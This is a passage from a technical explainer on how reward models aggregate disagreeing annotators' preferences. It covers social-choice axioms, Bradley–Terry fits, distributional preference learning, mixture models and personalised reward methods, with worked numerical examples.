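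(The published proof gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, which would make it prefer c. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect vector and that the theorem holds once it is corrected.)

Switching to another standard loss doesn't help. Ge and colleagues prove that a counterexample exists for every convex loss that never decreases as the model disagrees more with an annotator, as long as the loss can fall below its value at a tie when the model agrees with the annotator. The exponential, hinge and Bradley–Terry losses all meet these conditions.

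*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on how large the weights can grow. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Comparisons that point in a common direction, or that involve very different responses, then have the most influence on how the limited weight is distributed. The paper also shows that an explicit cap on the size of the weights can cause the same failure even with a single, perfectly consistent annotator.

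### Do richer models avoid the problem?

Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that extra flexibility doesn't remove the failure if it has a fixed limit. Their result covers polynomials of any fixed degree and, with suitable bounds on the parameters, neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two.

For polynomials of degree k, the construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, or 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Two thirds of the annotators care only about the first feature and one third only about the second. The two groups agree on only one pair, in which one response has slightly more of both features. The remaining responses are placed so that only one polynomial of degree k or less gives the best scores to all of them. That polynomial falls as the two features rise, so it gives the response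 that everyone prefers a lower score than the other one in the pair.

These theorems show that every model of limited size fails on some dataset, but which dataset can depend on the model. A network large enough to score each response in a given dataset independently would follow the Borda order on that dataset and respect unanimity.

Nasipuri and colleagues point out that even a linear model can produce any ranking of the responses if the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features and the features are not specially aligned. A linear model on an embedding with hundreds of dimensions could therefore rank ten responses to one prompt in any order. Linearity still constrains the model because the same weights must also score the responses to every other prompt.

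A more detailed embedding cannot settle a conflict between annotators, though. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides a reward model's excess loss, the loss above the minimum possible for any predictor, into two parts. One part comes from embeddings that treat different responses as the same. The other comes from win probabilities that no set of scores can reproduce, such as those in a majority cycle. A more detailed embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second, because the responses it distinguishes can form cycles that a coarser embedding would hide.

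In the paper's smallest example, three responses have two yes-or-no features and the same win probabilities as the three rotating rankings. The model can distinguish all three responses with both features but confuses two of them with only the first. Its best fit is a three-way tie in both cases. The excess loss is also the same, about 0.057 per comparison, and only its classification changes.

In the paper's experiments, which included ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total excess loss was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. When a larger embedding has a higher loss, the likely cause is how the scores were fitted, not the extra detail itself. The theory assumes that each larger embedding retains everything in the smaller one, so a model could produce the same scores without using the extra detail, and the best achievable loss can't rise.

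### How often does this happen?

Nasipuri and colleagues measured the rate using data from an experiment on machine-assisted deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They took 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in all, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to fixed 768-dimensional embeddings.

The fitted model reversed the preference on 2.2% of the pairs where all five people agreed, and reversed the majority's preference on 22.7% of the pairs where they split. The second figure is hard to interpret, because Borda would reverse some majorities even with free scores. But Borda would never reverse a unanimous pair, so the 2.2% must come from shared parameters or incomplete training. Most of the unanimous agreement was probably real, because the reported rates imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, whereas five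 people choosing at random would all agree on only one pair in sixteen.

The researchers also fitted linear scores with a method that directly penalises reversals. This reduced reversals to 0.4% of unanimous pairs and 1.7% of the others. So some linear weights preserve nearly all the agreements, but the Bradley–Terry fit didn't produce them. However, the researchers counted reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting, so we can't tell which method would do better on new statements.

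Training a full reward model adjusts the embedding as well as the final layer, so the model has more freedom to satisfy unanimous pairs. Its violation rate on its own training data is probably below 2.2%, but none of these papers measures it. The rate on unseen responses could be higher. Dai and Fleisig propose a version of unanimity that covers responses outside the data and the whole population from which annotators come, so counting training errors cannot establish that a model satisfies it.

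The harm also depends on the size of the reversed gap. In the six-response example, c leads c′ by 0.018. With β = 3, reinforcement learning would raise the odds of c against c′ by about 5%. That hardly matters if the two responses differ by a comma, but it matters more if they differ in the dose of a medicine. An embedding may place two texts with different doses close together.

Hundreds of annotators rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles. A developer might collect separate judgments of which response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful, then fit one score to all of them. The model could then give the lower score to a response that is better on all three counts.

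They also suggest a remedy that changes the data instead of the loss. If the differences between compared responses are spread equally across all directions of the feature space and all have the same length, a linear fit satisfies unanimity under suitable assumptions, although it can still reverse majorities. Real responses are unlikely to fill a feature space so evenly. But the result gives developers a reason to check whether most of their comparisons vary along the same few features, as in the six-response example.

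### Near-duplicates

The copies in that example were constructed for a proof, but language models often produce near-duplicates. Ten sampled answers to a question may include seven versions of the same answer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response X to response Y, and the developer then adds Y′, a slightly clumsier version of Y. The same 60% rank the three responses X, Y, Y′, and the other 40% rank them Y, Y′, X.

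| Response | Wins with X and Y only | Wins with Y′ added | Wins if people are indifferent between Y and Y′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Y | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Y′ | – | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Each entry is the sum of a response's win probabilities. X beats Y when they are the only two responses, but adding Y′, a clumsier copy of Y, puts Y first because everyone prefers Y to Y′. The win probabilities are the same as in the colour example, with Y as red, X as blue and Y′ as green, so the free fit puts Y ahead of X by 0.31. If people are indifferent between Y and Y′, X stays first.

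Shared parameters can help here. If the embedding can't distinguish Y from Y′, both get the same score, and the best fit puts X ahead of them by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The model then misses a unanimous preference, as it did with c and c′, but here this keeps the trivial difference between Y and Y′ from determining whether Y ranks above X. Whether a trained network ranks X or Y first therefore depends on how finely it separates similar texts.

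Copies can also change the result when nobody prefers one copy to another, because they make one kind of opponent more common. In the colour example, a batch of near-copies of green could put red ahead of blue this way.

Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a correction, which Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey. It aims to give a near-copy of a response almost the same score as the original, and to leave all other scores almost unchanged when the copy is added. The standard Bradley–Terry fit guarantees neither. Their method places the responses in a space where distance measures how different two texts are. Each response a gets a weight w(a), equal to the share of the space that lies closer to a than to any other response. The method multiplies the loss for each comparison between a and b by w(a) × w(b). Near-copies share one region, so adding more of them hardly changes their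 combined weight.

Suppose the versions of green together occupy 10% of the space. The weighted Borda score of red minus that of blue is then 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = −0.05, so blue leads. If they occupied 30%, the difference would be +0.05 and red would lead. The result now depends on the choice of distance rather than the number of versions. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only relative to the embedding, the distance and the reference space that a developer chooses. An embedding that spreads out jokes and packs medical advice together would give each joke more weight as an opponent, even though no annotator asked for that weighting.

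The proof also assumes that win probabilities change gradually as the texts change. A response ties with itself, so two nearly identical responses must split annotators almost evenly. Everyone prefers Y to Y′, so the proof doesn't cover this pair if they count as nearly identical. If X has half of the space and Y and Y′ have a quarter each, the weighted scores are 0.55 for X and 0.575 for Y, so Y still wins. The method protects against copies that people regard as equivalent, but people may not regard two similar texts as equivalent if one has a single wrong digit.

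### Labels that record only the majority

All of this assumes that developers fit the model to every answer. When they have several answers for a pair, they may keep only the majority's choice, and Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems have used such labels. With majority labels, every recorded win probability is 0 or 1. With free scores, the fit still ranks responses by average win rate, but that rate is now the share of rivals a response beats by majority vote, so the ranking follows the Copeland rule.

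Taking majority votes before fitting therefore changes the voting rule without changing the loss. In the colour example, blue wins two majority contests, red wins one and green none, so blue comes first. X also beats both Y and Y′. But adding a copy of an option can still change the result under Copeland. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all three are tied, but adding a copy of Z gives Y an extra win and X none.

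Majority labels also discard the size of the majority. In the grant example, training on the full data gives leaving the information out a reward 1.39 higher than including it. With majority labels, every comparison favours leaving it out, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only a penalty or the end of training limits the gap. An assistant that would have included the information a fifth of the time at β = 1 might then almost never include it.

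Linear scores create a further problem. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting them to majority labels recovers the majority ranking whenever some choice of weights can produce it. But they also prove that no linear rule that uses only majority labels can always preserve unanimous preferences. Sometimes no choice of weights matches every majority, so the rule has to reverse at least one. It may reverse a unanimous one, because the labels don't distinguish it from a 51% majority.

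### One answer per pair

According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) show that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and selects Condorcet winners if a single annotator labels each comparison, as is the case in much preference data. This seems to contradict the Borda theorem, because Borda does neither in general.

The two results start from different data. The Borda theorem uses the win probabilities of a whole population. With one label per pair, each recorded probability is 0 or 1, as it would be with majority labels, but it reflects only one person's choice. An unconstrained fit ranks responses by their recorded wins, and if the recorded choices form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it.

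That ranking can differ from the population's. In the colour example, if a separately drawn random person labels each pair, blue beats red with probability 0.6, blue beats green with probability 0.6, and red always beats green. The fit then ranks blue first 36% of the time and red first 40% of the time. In the other 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three colours tie. Blue therefore comes first less often than red, even though it would win a majority vote of the population against either other colour. On average, the colours' recorded win counts still follow the Borda order.

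How a trained network generalises determines which result it comes closer to. Imagine 1,000 prompts that ask for a favourite colour in slightly different words, each with its own set of labels, one per pair of colours. A network that memorised every label would give each prompt its own ranking, with blue first for some and red first for others. A network that treated the prompts as one question would in effect have 1,000 answers per pair. It would find blue chosen over red about 60% of the time, but its best fit would still put red first for every prompt, as Borda does. Developers want a reward model to generalise in this way, since memorised labels don't help with new prompts. So even data with a single answer per pair can push a network towards the Borda order, to the extent that it learns what similar prompts have in common.

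## Can a model detect disagreement it was not told about?

A standard reward model's scores do not show whether annotators disagreed. The 80% majority in the grant example would produce the same scores whether the annotators formed two camps or were all slightly unsure. Shirali and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang, Wang and colleagues that Bradley–Terry models do not distinguish unanimous agreement from a majority opinion on divided pairs. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the model estimates a spread as well as a score. DPL uses the same anonymous comparisons and needs no record of the hidden context.

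### A range of utilities for each response

DPL gives each response a probability distribution over utilities. The wider the distribution, the more the response's utility depends on context. Where context matters, the distribution should stay wide even with unlimited comparisons, because its width doesn't represent a shortage of data.

The mean-and-variance version uses normal distributions. The network has two outputs for each response, a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and when an annotator chooses a over b the loss is

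−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

This is Thurstone's formula from 1927, except that a neural network now works out the means and spreads from the text.

The categorical version fixes ten evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 1 and learns a probability for each. Let q(a,i) be the probability that response a has the i-th utility. The predicted chance that a beats b is

Σ q(a,i) q(b,j) × (1 if i > j, ½ if i = j, 0 if i < j)

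summed over all i and j, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that chance. Unlike a normal distribution, this one can have two peaks, which suits a response that people either love or hate. The researchers also gave the network a small reward for spreading its probabilities out, because this made training more stable.

The model can learn a response's spread from its win rates against opponents of different quality, because a contested response does better against good opponents and worse against poor ones than a less contested response with the same mean. Suppose response a has a mean of 0 and meets opponents with means of 1, 0 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a also has a standard deviation of 1, it wins 24%, 50% and 76% of the time. If its standard deviation is 3, it wins 38%, 50% and 62%. The model can't infer the spread from a single pair, since a 76% win rate fits either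 a small lead with narrow distributions or a large lead with wide ones.

To measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r² from regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses)

If the means have a variance of 4 and the average variance within a response is 1, r² is 0.8, and the model attributes the other 20% of the variation to hidden context.

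DPL can also change which response ranks highest, because a risk-averse developer can score each response by a low quantile of its distribution instead of its mean. The researchers used the 0.01 quantile, the utility that a response falls below in only 1% of contexts. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, this is μ − 2.33s. A response with mean 2 and standard deviation 3 scores about −5, while one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 scores about −0.2 and ranks higher.

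### The 2023 experiments

The first test of DPL used a simulated problem in which the responses are numbers between 0 and 1. A response below 0.8 has a utility equal to its number in every context. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is twice the number in half of the contexts and zero in the other half. Average utility therefore rises all the way to 1, but the Borda score drops from 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.45 at 0.8. The standard model followed the Borda score, as the theory predicts. DPL gave wide distributions to the responses above 0.8, where utility depends on context.

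They then trained versions of the 2023 language model Llama-2-7B on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, after GPT-3.5 relabelled half of them to hide the objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs only 63% of the time, so the labels were quite noisy even without a change of objective.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
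|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined data, so DPL did register the hidden objective. But r² was 0.53 for mixed objectives in one version and for a single objective in the other, so a developer with only one dataset wouldn't know whether 0.53 was low. Calculating r² over many prompts is also a problem, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the mean of every response to one prompt changes r² but none of the predicted choices.

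Another test counted how often a reward model preferred the harmful response in 187 pairs, each containing one safe and one harmful response. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
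| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, scored by low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, scored by low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both DPL models did worse than the standard model when they scored responses by the mean, but better when they used a low quantile. With the low quantile, categorical DPL preferred the harmful response in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, though its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. The mean-and-variance version improved on the standard model by only nine pairs, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs. The researchers also didn't train a language model on these scores. Reinforcement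 learning would push the language model toward responses that score high at the low quantile, and some of those would be responses whose spread DPL had underestimated.

Low-quantile scoring protects people who would lose from a response by ignoring how much others would gain, but it doesn't favour safety as such. It penalises whichever response has the wider spread, which could be a refusal if annotators find it harmless but useless. In the grant example, the low quantile for including the information is −1, its value to the richer students, so a risk-averse assistant would leave it out, as the standard model does. With the cruel joke that 5% of annotators loved, the same scoring leads to the refusal that most people would want.

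Siththaranjan and colleagues also encourage developers to read the responses with the widest distributions before releasing a model. This use of DPL is less demanding because a false alarm wastes only some reading time.

### When one person judges both responses

DPL calculates the chance that a beats b as if the utilities of a and b were drawn separately, but the same person judges both. Suppose a is worth 10 in one context and 0 in another, and b is worth 9 and −1 in the same two contexts. If the contexts are equally common, a wins every time. Separate draws from the two correct distributions give a only 75% of the wins, because they sometimes pair a's bad context with b's good one.

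The variance of the gap between two utilities is

s(a)² + s(b)² − 2 × covariance of a and b

and in this example it is 25 + 25 − 50 = 0. DPL omits the last term. (Thurstone's most general formula includes it.) A DPL model trained on these choices would see a win every time, so it would move the two distributions apart or narrow them until they no longer overlapped. It would then miss the effect of context on both responses.

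With a third response, c, that is always worth 5, the result is stranger.

| Response | Utility in context 1 | Utility in context 2 | A DPL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | always 2 |
| b | 9 | −1 | always 1 |
| c | 5 | 5 | 3 or 0, equally likely |

In the data, a always beats b, and each of them beats c half the time. If each response's utility is drawn separately, the distributions in the last column reproduce those figures exactly. The fitted distributions show no disagreement about a or b and a lot about c, even though c is the only response whose true utility never changes. Low-quantile scoring would then rank a first and c last, but applied to the true utilities it would rank c first.

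Neither more data nor complete rankings would correct this. If we subtract 10 from every utility in context 1, the three responses are worth 0, −1 and −5 in context 1 and 0, −1 and 5 in context 2. Every choice stays the same, but now only c's utility differs between the contexts. Which response looks contested depends on where we set the zero on each person's utility scale, and choices don't reveal that. At best, they show how the gaps between responses vary.

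DPL should do better when context affects only a few responses, as in the simulated problem, where it had no effect on 80% of them. The mistake is more likely when context raises or lowers the scores of many responses together, as it does for long responses if some annotators dislike length.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method that minimises an average loss over the data can use anonymous comparisons to consistently estimate even how much the utility gap between two responses varies across people. This class includes DPL and most practical learning methods.

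### Indifference looks like an even split

Halpern and colleagues give a simple example of what pooled comparisons leave out. In one population, nobody cares which response they get. In another, half the people strongly want one response and half strongly want the other. Each response gets 50% of the choices in both populations. DPL can fit either population with equal means and any amount of spread, so the spread it learns would depend on details of training.

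The same thing can happen when everyone has a firm ranking. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations that rank three options. In one, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank them a, b, c and half c, b, a. Both populations split evenly on every pair of options, but only the second has two opposing camps.

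A question that offers all three options at once separates them. When people choose their favourite of the three, b gets a third of the choices in the mixed population and none in the divided one. Ouaguenouni and colleagues classify measures of disagreement by the largest set of options that such a question has to include. One measure that needs sets of three is rank variance, which is how much an option's place varies from person to person:

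Σ p(a,b)(1 − p(a,b)) + Σ [p(a,b,c) − p(a,b) p(a,c)]

Here p(a,b,c) is the share of people who choose a from all three, the first sum runs over the rivals b, and the second runs over ordered pairs of different rivals. In each person's ranking, a beats every rival placed below it, and the formula gives the variance of a's number of wins across people. The first sum would be the whole variance if a's wins over different rivals were unrelated. The second accounts for how much those wins tend to go together, which pairwise data don't record. The variance is ½ + 2(⅓ − ¼) = 0.67 in the mixed population and ½ + 2(½ − ¼) = 1 in the divided one.

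Even with full rankings, disagreement can be measured in different ways. Another measure, divisiveness, compares the Borda points that option a gets from people who prefer it to a rival b with the points it gets from people who prefer b, and repeats this for each rival. In one example with 15 options, 5% of people rank a first and 95% rank it last. The rank variance is 9.3, half of what it would be if all rankings were equally common. Divisiveness is 14, the highest possible value, and would be the same if half the people ranked a first and half ranked it last. Rank variance falls as one group gets smaller, while divisiveness here depends only on how far apart the groups are. A developer worried about a case like the grant would probably want to use divisiveness.

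Questions with three options are not always enough either. For any size k, Ouaguenouni and colleagues construct two populations that give the same answers to every question with up to k options but different answers to some question with k + 1.

Pairs are enough if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Suppose a, b and c are a short, a medium and a long summary. Anyone who prefers short to medium must like short best, and anyone who prefers long to medium must like long best. If both comparisons split evenly, half the people like short best and half like long best, so the population must be the divided one. Pairs are also enough under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. But that model gives each response one score shared by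 everyone, so it assumes the disagreement doesn't exist.

### Finding two groups in pooled comparisons

A weaker assumption is that there are two groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry model. If the first group supplies a share w of the answers, then

p(a,b) = w σ(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) + (1 − w) σ(r₂(a) − r₂(b))

Statisticians call this a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For n responses, recovering the two sets of scores and w from the pooled win probabilities alone would require finding 2(n − 1) + 1 unknowns from n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. Four responses give seven unknowns and only six probabilities, while five give nine unknowns and ten probabilities.

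Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that with at least five responses, the pooled probabilities in nearly all cases determine both sets of scores and w, except for which group is called the first. The exceptions have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being one. The proof rewrites the problem as a system of polynomial equations. The researchers used algebra software to check that in one numerical case the only solutions are the true one and the same solution with the two groups swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to almost every other case.

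The mixture theorem is consistent with the impossibility result of Shirali and colleagues. Their result rules out a method that works for every population, while the theorem assumes exactly two groups and allows exceptions. They also suggest that further assumptions might make it possible to identify types from anonymous data.

One important exception occurs when the groups are the same size and have exactly opposite scores. Every pair then splits 50–50, however strongly people feel, so the population is indistinguishable from an indifferent one. Such exact symmetry is unlikely in practice, but groups that come close to it are still hard to detect. With opposite scores and a 51–49 split, every win probability lies between 49% and 51%, and identifying the groups from such small differences would take an enormous number of comparisons.

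The theorem doesn't account for sampling error or the difficulty of the computation. It also requires comparisons of every pair among five responses to the same prompt, and none of the preference datasets described earlier is built that way. Community Alignment, for instance, has four responses in each set. A reward model might pool evidence across prompts, but the theorem doesn't cover that. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls mixture models practically appealing but "notoriously difficult to analyze".

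### What richer questions add

Developers can avoid many of these limits by asking different questions. The table shows how three populations would answer different questions about a, b and c. The indifferent people choose at random each time, and everyone else answers consistently.

| Population | Choose a over b | Choose b as the best of three | Choose a over b and b over c | Give the same answer about a and b twice |
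|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| All six rankings equally common | 50% | 33% | 17% | 100% |
| Two opposite camps | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Asking annotators to choose the best of three options reveals when they are split into two camps, but it doesn't distinguish indifferent annotators from ones who hold a wide variety of firm views. Two answers known to come from the same person distinguish all three populations, and the developer doesn't need to know who that person is.

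A survey by Halpern and colleagues describes results by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues for annotators who score responses by a weighted sum of known features. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the data can't show which of two responses is better under a more egalitarian standard. If each makes two, the data determine the whole distribution of annotator types, under what the survey calls mild structural conditions. A developer could then apply average utility or any other standard.

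Shirali and colleagues use linked answers more narrowly, to estimate how much a utility gap varies across annotators. Suppose half of the annotators choose b over a 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The pooled share is 50%, so if the annotators were all alike, 25% would choose b twice in a row. In fact, (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% would. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of the choice probability across people. Dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve at 50% gives an estimated variance of utility gaps of 0.16/0.0625 = 2.56. This is well below the true variance of 4.83 because the method treats the curve as a straight line, which is inaccurate for preferences this strong.

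Asking annotators the same question twice would make them look more consistent than they are, because people tend to remember a question they have just answered. One method avoids this by training a model on two different comparisons from each annotator, then using it to predict what the answers would be if a comparison were repeated. This assumes that an annotator's two answers are related only through their lasting preferences. If a bad mood affected both answers, the method would count its effect as disagreement.

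They then use the estimated variance to correct DPO. In a simulation with three types of user, standard DPO favoured compromise responses over those with the highest average utility. The corrected version favoured the same responses as the true optimum.

If a developer already knows the types, a panel with one annotator from each can reveal the average gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that an annotator chooses b over a are e^gap. Multiplying these odds across the panel gives the odds of a unanimous vote for b against a unanimous vote for a, e^(sum of gaps). With two types and gaps of 3 and −1, the panel is unanimous for b 25.6% of the time and for a 3.5% of the time. The odds are 7.4 to 1, or e², so the gaps sum to 2 and average 1.

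The other 71% of the panels disagree, and the method discards their answers. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, methods like DPO that train the language model directly on the comparisons can reliably find the best policy only if their loss ignores every panel that disagrees. Fitting a separate reward model to each type avoids discarding these answers, but requires more training and storage.

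**Best-of-three choices.** *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies normally distributed utilities that can be correlated across responses, which DPL doesn't allow. It proves that pairwise choices can't reveal the correlations. Suppose the utilities of three responses, a, b and c, have equal means and equal spreads. People then split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlations. If the utilities are independent, each response is the favourite of a third of people. If a and b are near-duplicates whose utilities rise and fall together, c is the favourite of half, and a and b share the rest. According to Halpern and colleagues, best-of-three choices make essentially everything in this model identifiable, again under suitable structural conditions. These choices still determine only relative utilities, so they would not settle whether a and b were contested or c was in the DPL example.

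Asking people to pick the best of three responses also helps to find groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show that a two-group mixture is identifiable from such choices among four responses instead of five, with the same kind of exceptions.

**Response times.** Halpern and colleagues note that the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. In the drift-diffusion model, a common psychological account of choice, people accumulate evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a threshold, and they reach it faster when the gap in utility is larger. If the threshold and the amount of noise are both 1, indifferent people take 1 unit of time on average. People whose evidence drifts towards their favourite at a rate of 2 take 0.48 units on average and choose it 98% of the time. Two equally large, opposing camps of such people would split 50–50, as indifferent people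 would, but in about half the time.

This works only if annotators have similar thresholds or the developer can estimate them, since a careful annotator with a strong preference may take as long as a hasty one with none. Annotation software can easily record the time, but it would include reading, and two long responses take a while to read even when the annotator has no doubt which is better.

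## How can a model represent groups or individuals separately?

A developer who knows that annotators disagree could train a separate reward model for each of them. But few annotators make enough choices to train one, and Shirali and colleagues point out that training and storing so many models would be expensive. Practical designs share most of the model among everyone and learn only a small part for each person or group. Some need full records of who answered, while others work from anonymous votes. All of them still need a voting rule when one answer has to serve everybody.

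### Predicting each annotator's answer

Jury learning needs the most information. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated the toxicity of social media comments from 0 to 4. Five people rated each comment, and each person rated at least 20 comments and reported their gender, race, politics and other background. The researchers trained a network to predict how any one of these people would rate a new comment, given the text, the person's groups and their individual identity. The groups help when someone has rated few comments, and the individual identity lets a prediction differ from what is typical of the group.

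A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version of the network given only the annotators' group labels missed by 0.81, and the full version by 0.61. Group labels alone therefore gave less than a third of the improvement, which fits the evidence that most disagreement lies within demographic groups. The standard classifier's error also varied more between groups, averaging 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for jury learning.

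To decide whether a comment is toxic, the operator describes a panel of, say, twelve people. The system draws annotators who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this for 100 panels and takes the median of the averages. As an invented example, suppose men would rate a comment 0.7 on average and women 1.4, and a score of 1 or more counts as toxic. A panel of six women and six men gives 1.05, so the comment is toxic. Replacing one woman with a man lowers the score to 0.99, so the comment no longer counts as toxic. The system can search for the smallest change in membership that reverses the verdict, which shows the operator how much the verdict depends on who is on the panel.

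Gordon and colleagues then asked people who moderate Discord and Reddit communities to design panels. On average, the share of non-White members in the sixteen usable panels was 2.9 times the share in the dataset. Using these panels changed 13.6% of decisions compared with a standard classifier, and the changes tended to affect comments that annotators disagreed about. But this comparison changed both the panel and the model, so some decisions would probably have changed even with a panel that mirrored the dataset.

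### Finding groups that nobody recorded

Many datasets have no background information about annotators, but a developer can still look for groups if the dataset records which choices came from the same annotator. The usual algorithm is expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing who belongs to each group and refitting each group's model. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) combines EM with DPO, so each group gets its own language model instead of its own reward model.

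With two groups, the guessing step uses Bayes' rule:

P(group 1 given the choices) = w₁L₁ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the current estimates of the groups' shares, and L₁ and L₂ are the probabilities that each group's model assigns to all of the annotator's choices. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the models predict that members of group 1 choose the longer response 80% of the time and those of group 2 only 20%. An annotator who chose the longer response in three of four comparisons has L₁ = 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 and L₂ = 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.006, so the probability that the annotator belongs to group 1 is 94%. In the refitting step, this annotator's choices count with weight 0.94 towards group 1's model and 0.06 towards group 2's. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

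One choice for the longer response would have given only 80%, so the method works much better with several choices per person. EM can settle on a poor division, so developers usually run it from several starting points. They also have to decide how many groups to look for. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that choices between two responses may not be enough to separate the groups, so they recommend collecting choices among three. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares training several models instead of one to electing a committee instead of a single winner.

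A simpler version puts each annotator in a single cluster. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, recommend this when there is too little data to model individuals. A larger cluster provides more data for its model but includes more people whom the model describes badly.

A developer who has a model for each group still has to choose which one to follow. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. This method doesn't always protect minorities, and in the grant example it would leave the information out. Including it gives the low-income students 10 and the others −1, so the worst-off group gets −1. Leaving it out gives both groups 0.

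As in the example of Ann and Ben, the result depends on where the developer sets the zero of each group's utilities. If we subtract 10 from both of the low-income students' utilities, the max-min choice is to include the information.

A developer can avoid this by measuring each group's loss relative to its own favourite response. The low-income students lose 10 if the information is left out, and the others lose 1 if it is included, so a developer who minimises the largest loss would include it, wherever each group's zero is set. The two groups' losses must still be comparable. Both versions also ignore group size, so if EM finds one more small group with unusual tastes, that group can change the answer for everyone.

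### A few numbers for each person

A model for a group treats its members alike. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, instead uses low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), a method from Bose and colleagues (2025) that describes each person by a short list of weights. LoRe learns K basis scores that everyone shares, and person i's score for response a is

rᵢ(a) = wᵢ₁v₁(a) + wᵢ₂v₂(a) + … + wᵢₖvₖ(a)

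The weights cannot be negative, and they sum to 1. Training adjusts the bases and each person's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. It requires a record of which choices came from the same person, but no other information about that person.

In this invented example, one basis rewards detail and the other rewards plain language, though real bases rarely have such clear meanings. Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and Tom's are 0.2 and 0.8.

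| Response | Detail basis | Plain-language basis | Ana's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Plain | 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

Ana likes the detailed response best and Tom the plain one, although the same two basis scores produce both rankings. The model predicts that Ana chooses the detailed response over the mixed one 73% of the time, and that Tom does 12% of the time.

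When a new user arrives, the bases stay fixed and the system fits only the weights, in this example a single number. Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a new user. Park and colleagues' theory of a similar method explains why so few can be enough. Everyone's comparisons reduce the error in the shared part, so a person's own comparisons are needed only to fit a few weights. Their guarantee assumes that people's tastes vary in enough directions to reveal every aspect of the shared part.

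The short list also limits which people the model can describe. In the example, it cannot describe someone who likes the mixed response best. That response scores 3 for everyone, while a person with weight w on detail scores the detailed response at 5w and the plain one at 8(1 − w). For every w from 0 to 1, at least one of these is above 3. A third basis would fix this, but it would add another weight to estimate for each new user. Freedman lets weights be negative, so that one person can dislike a quality that another likes.

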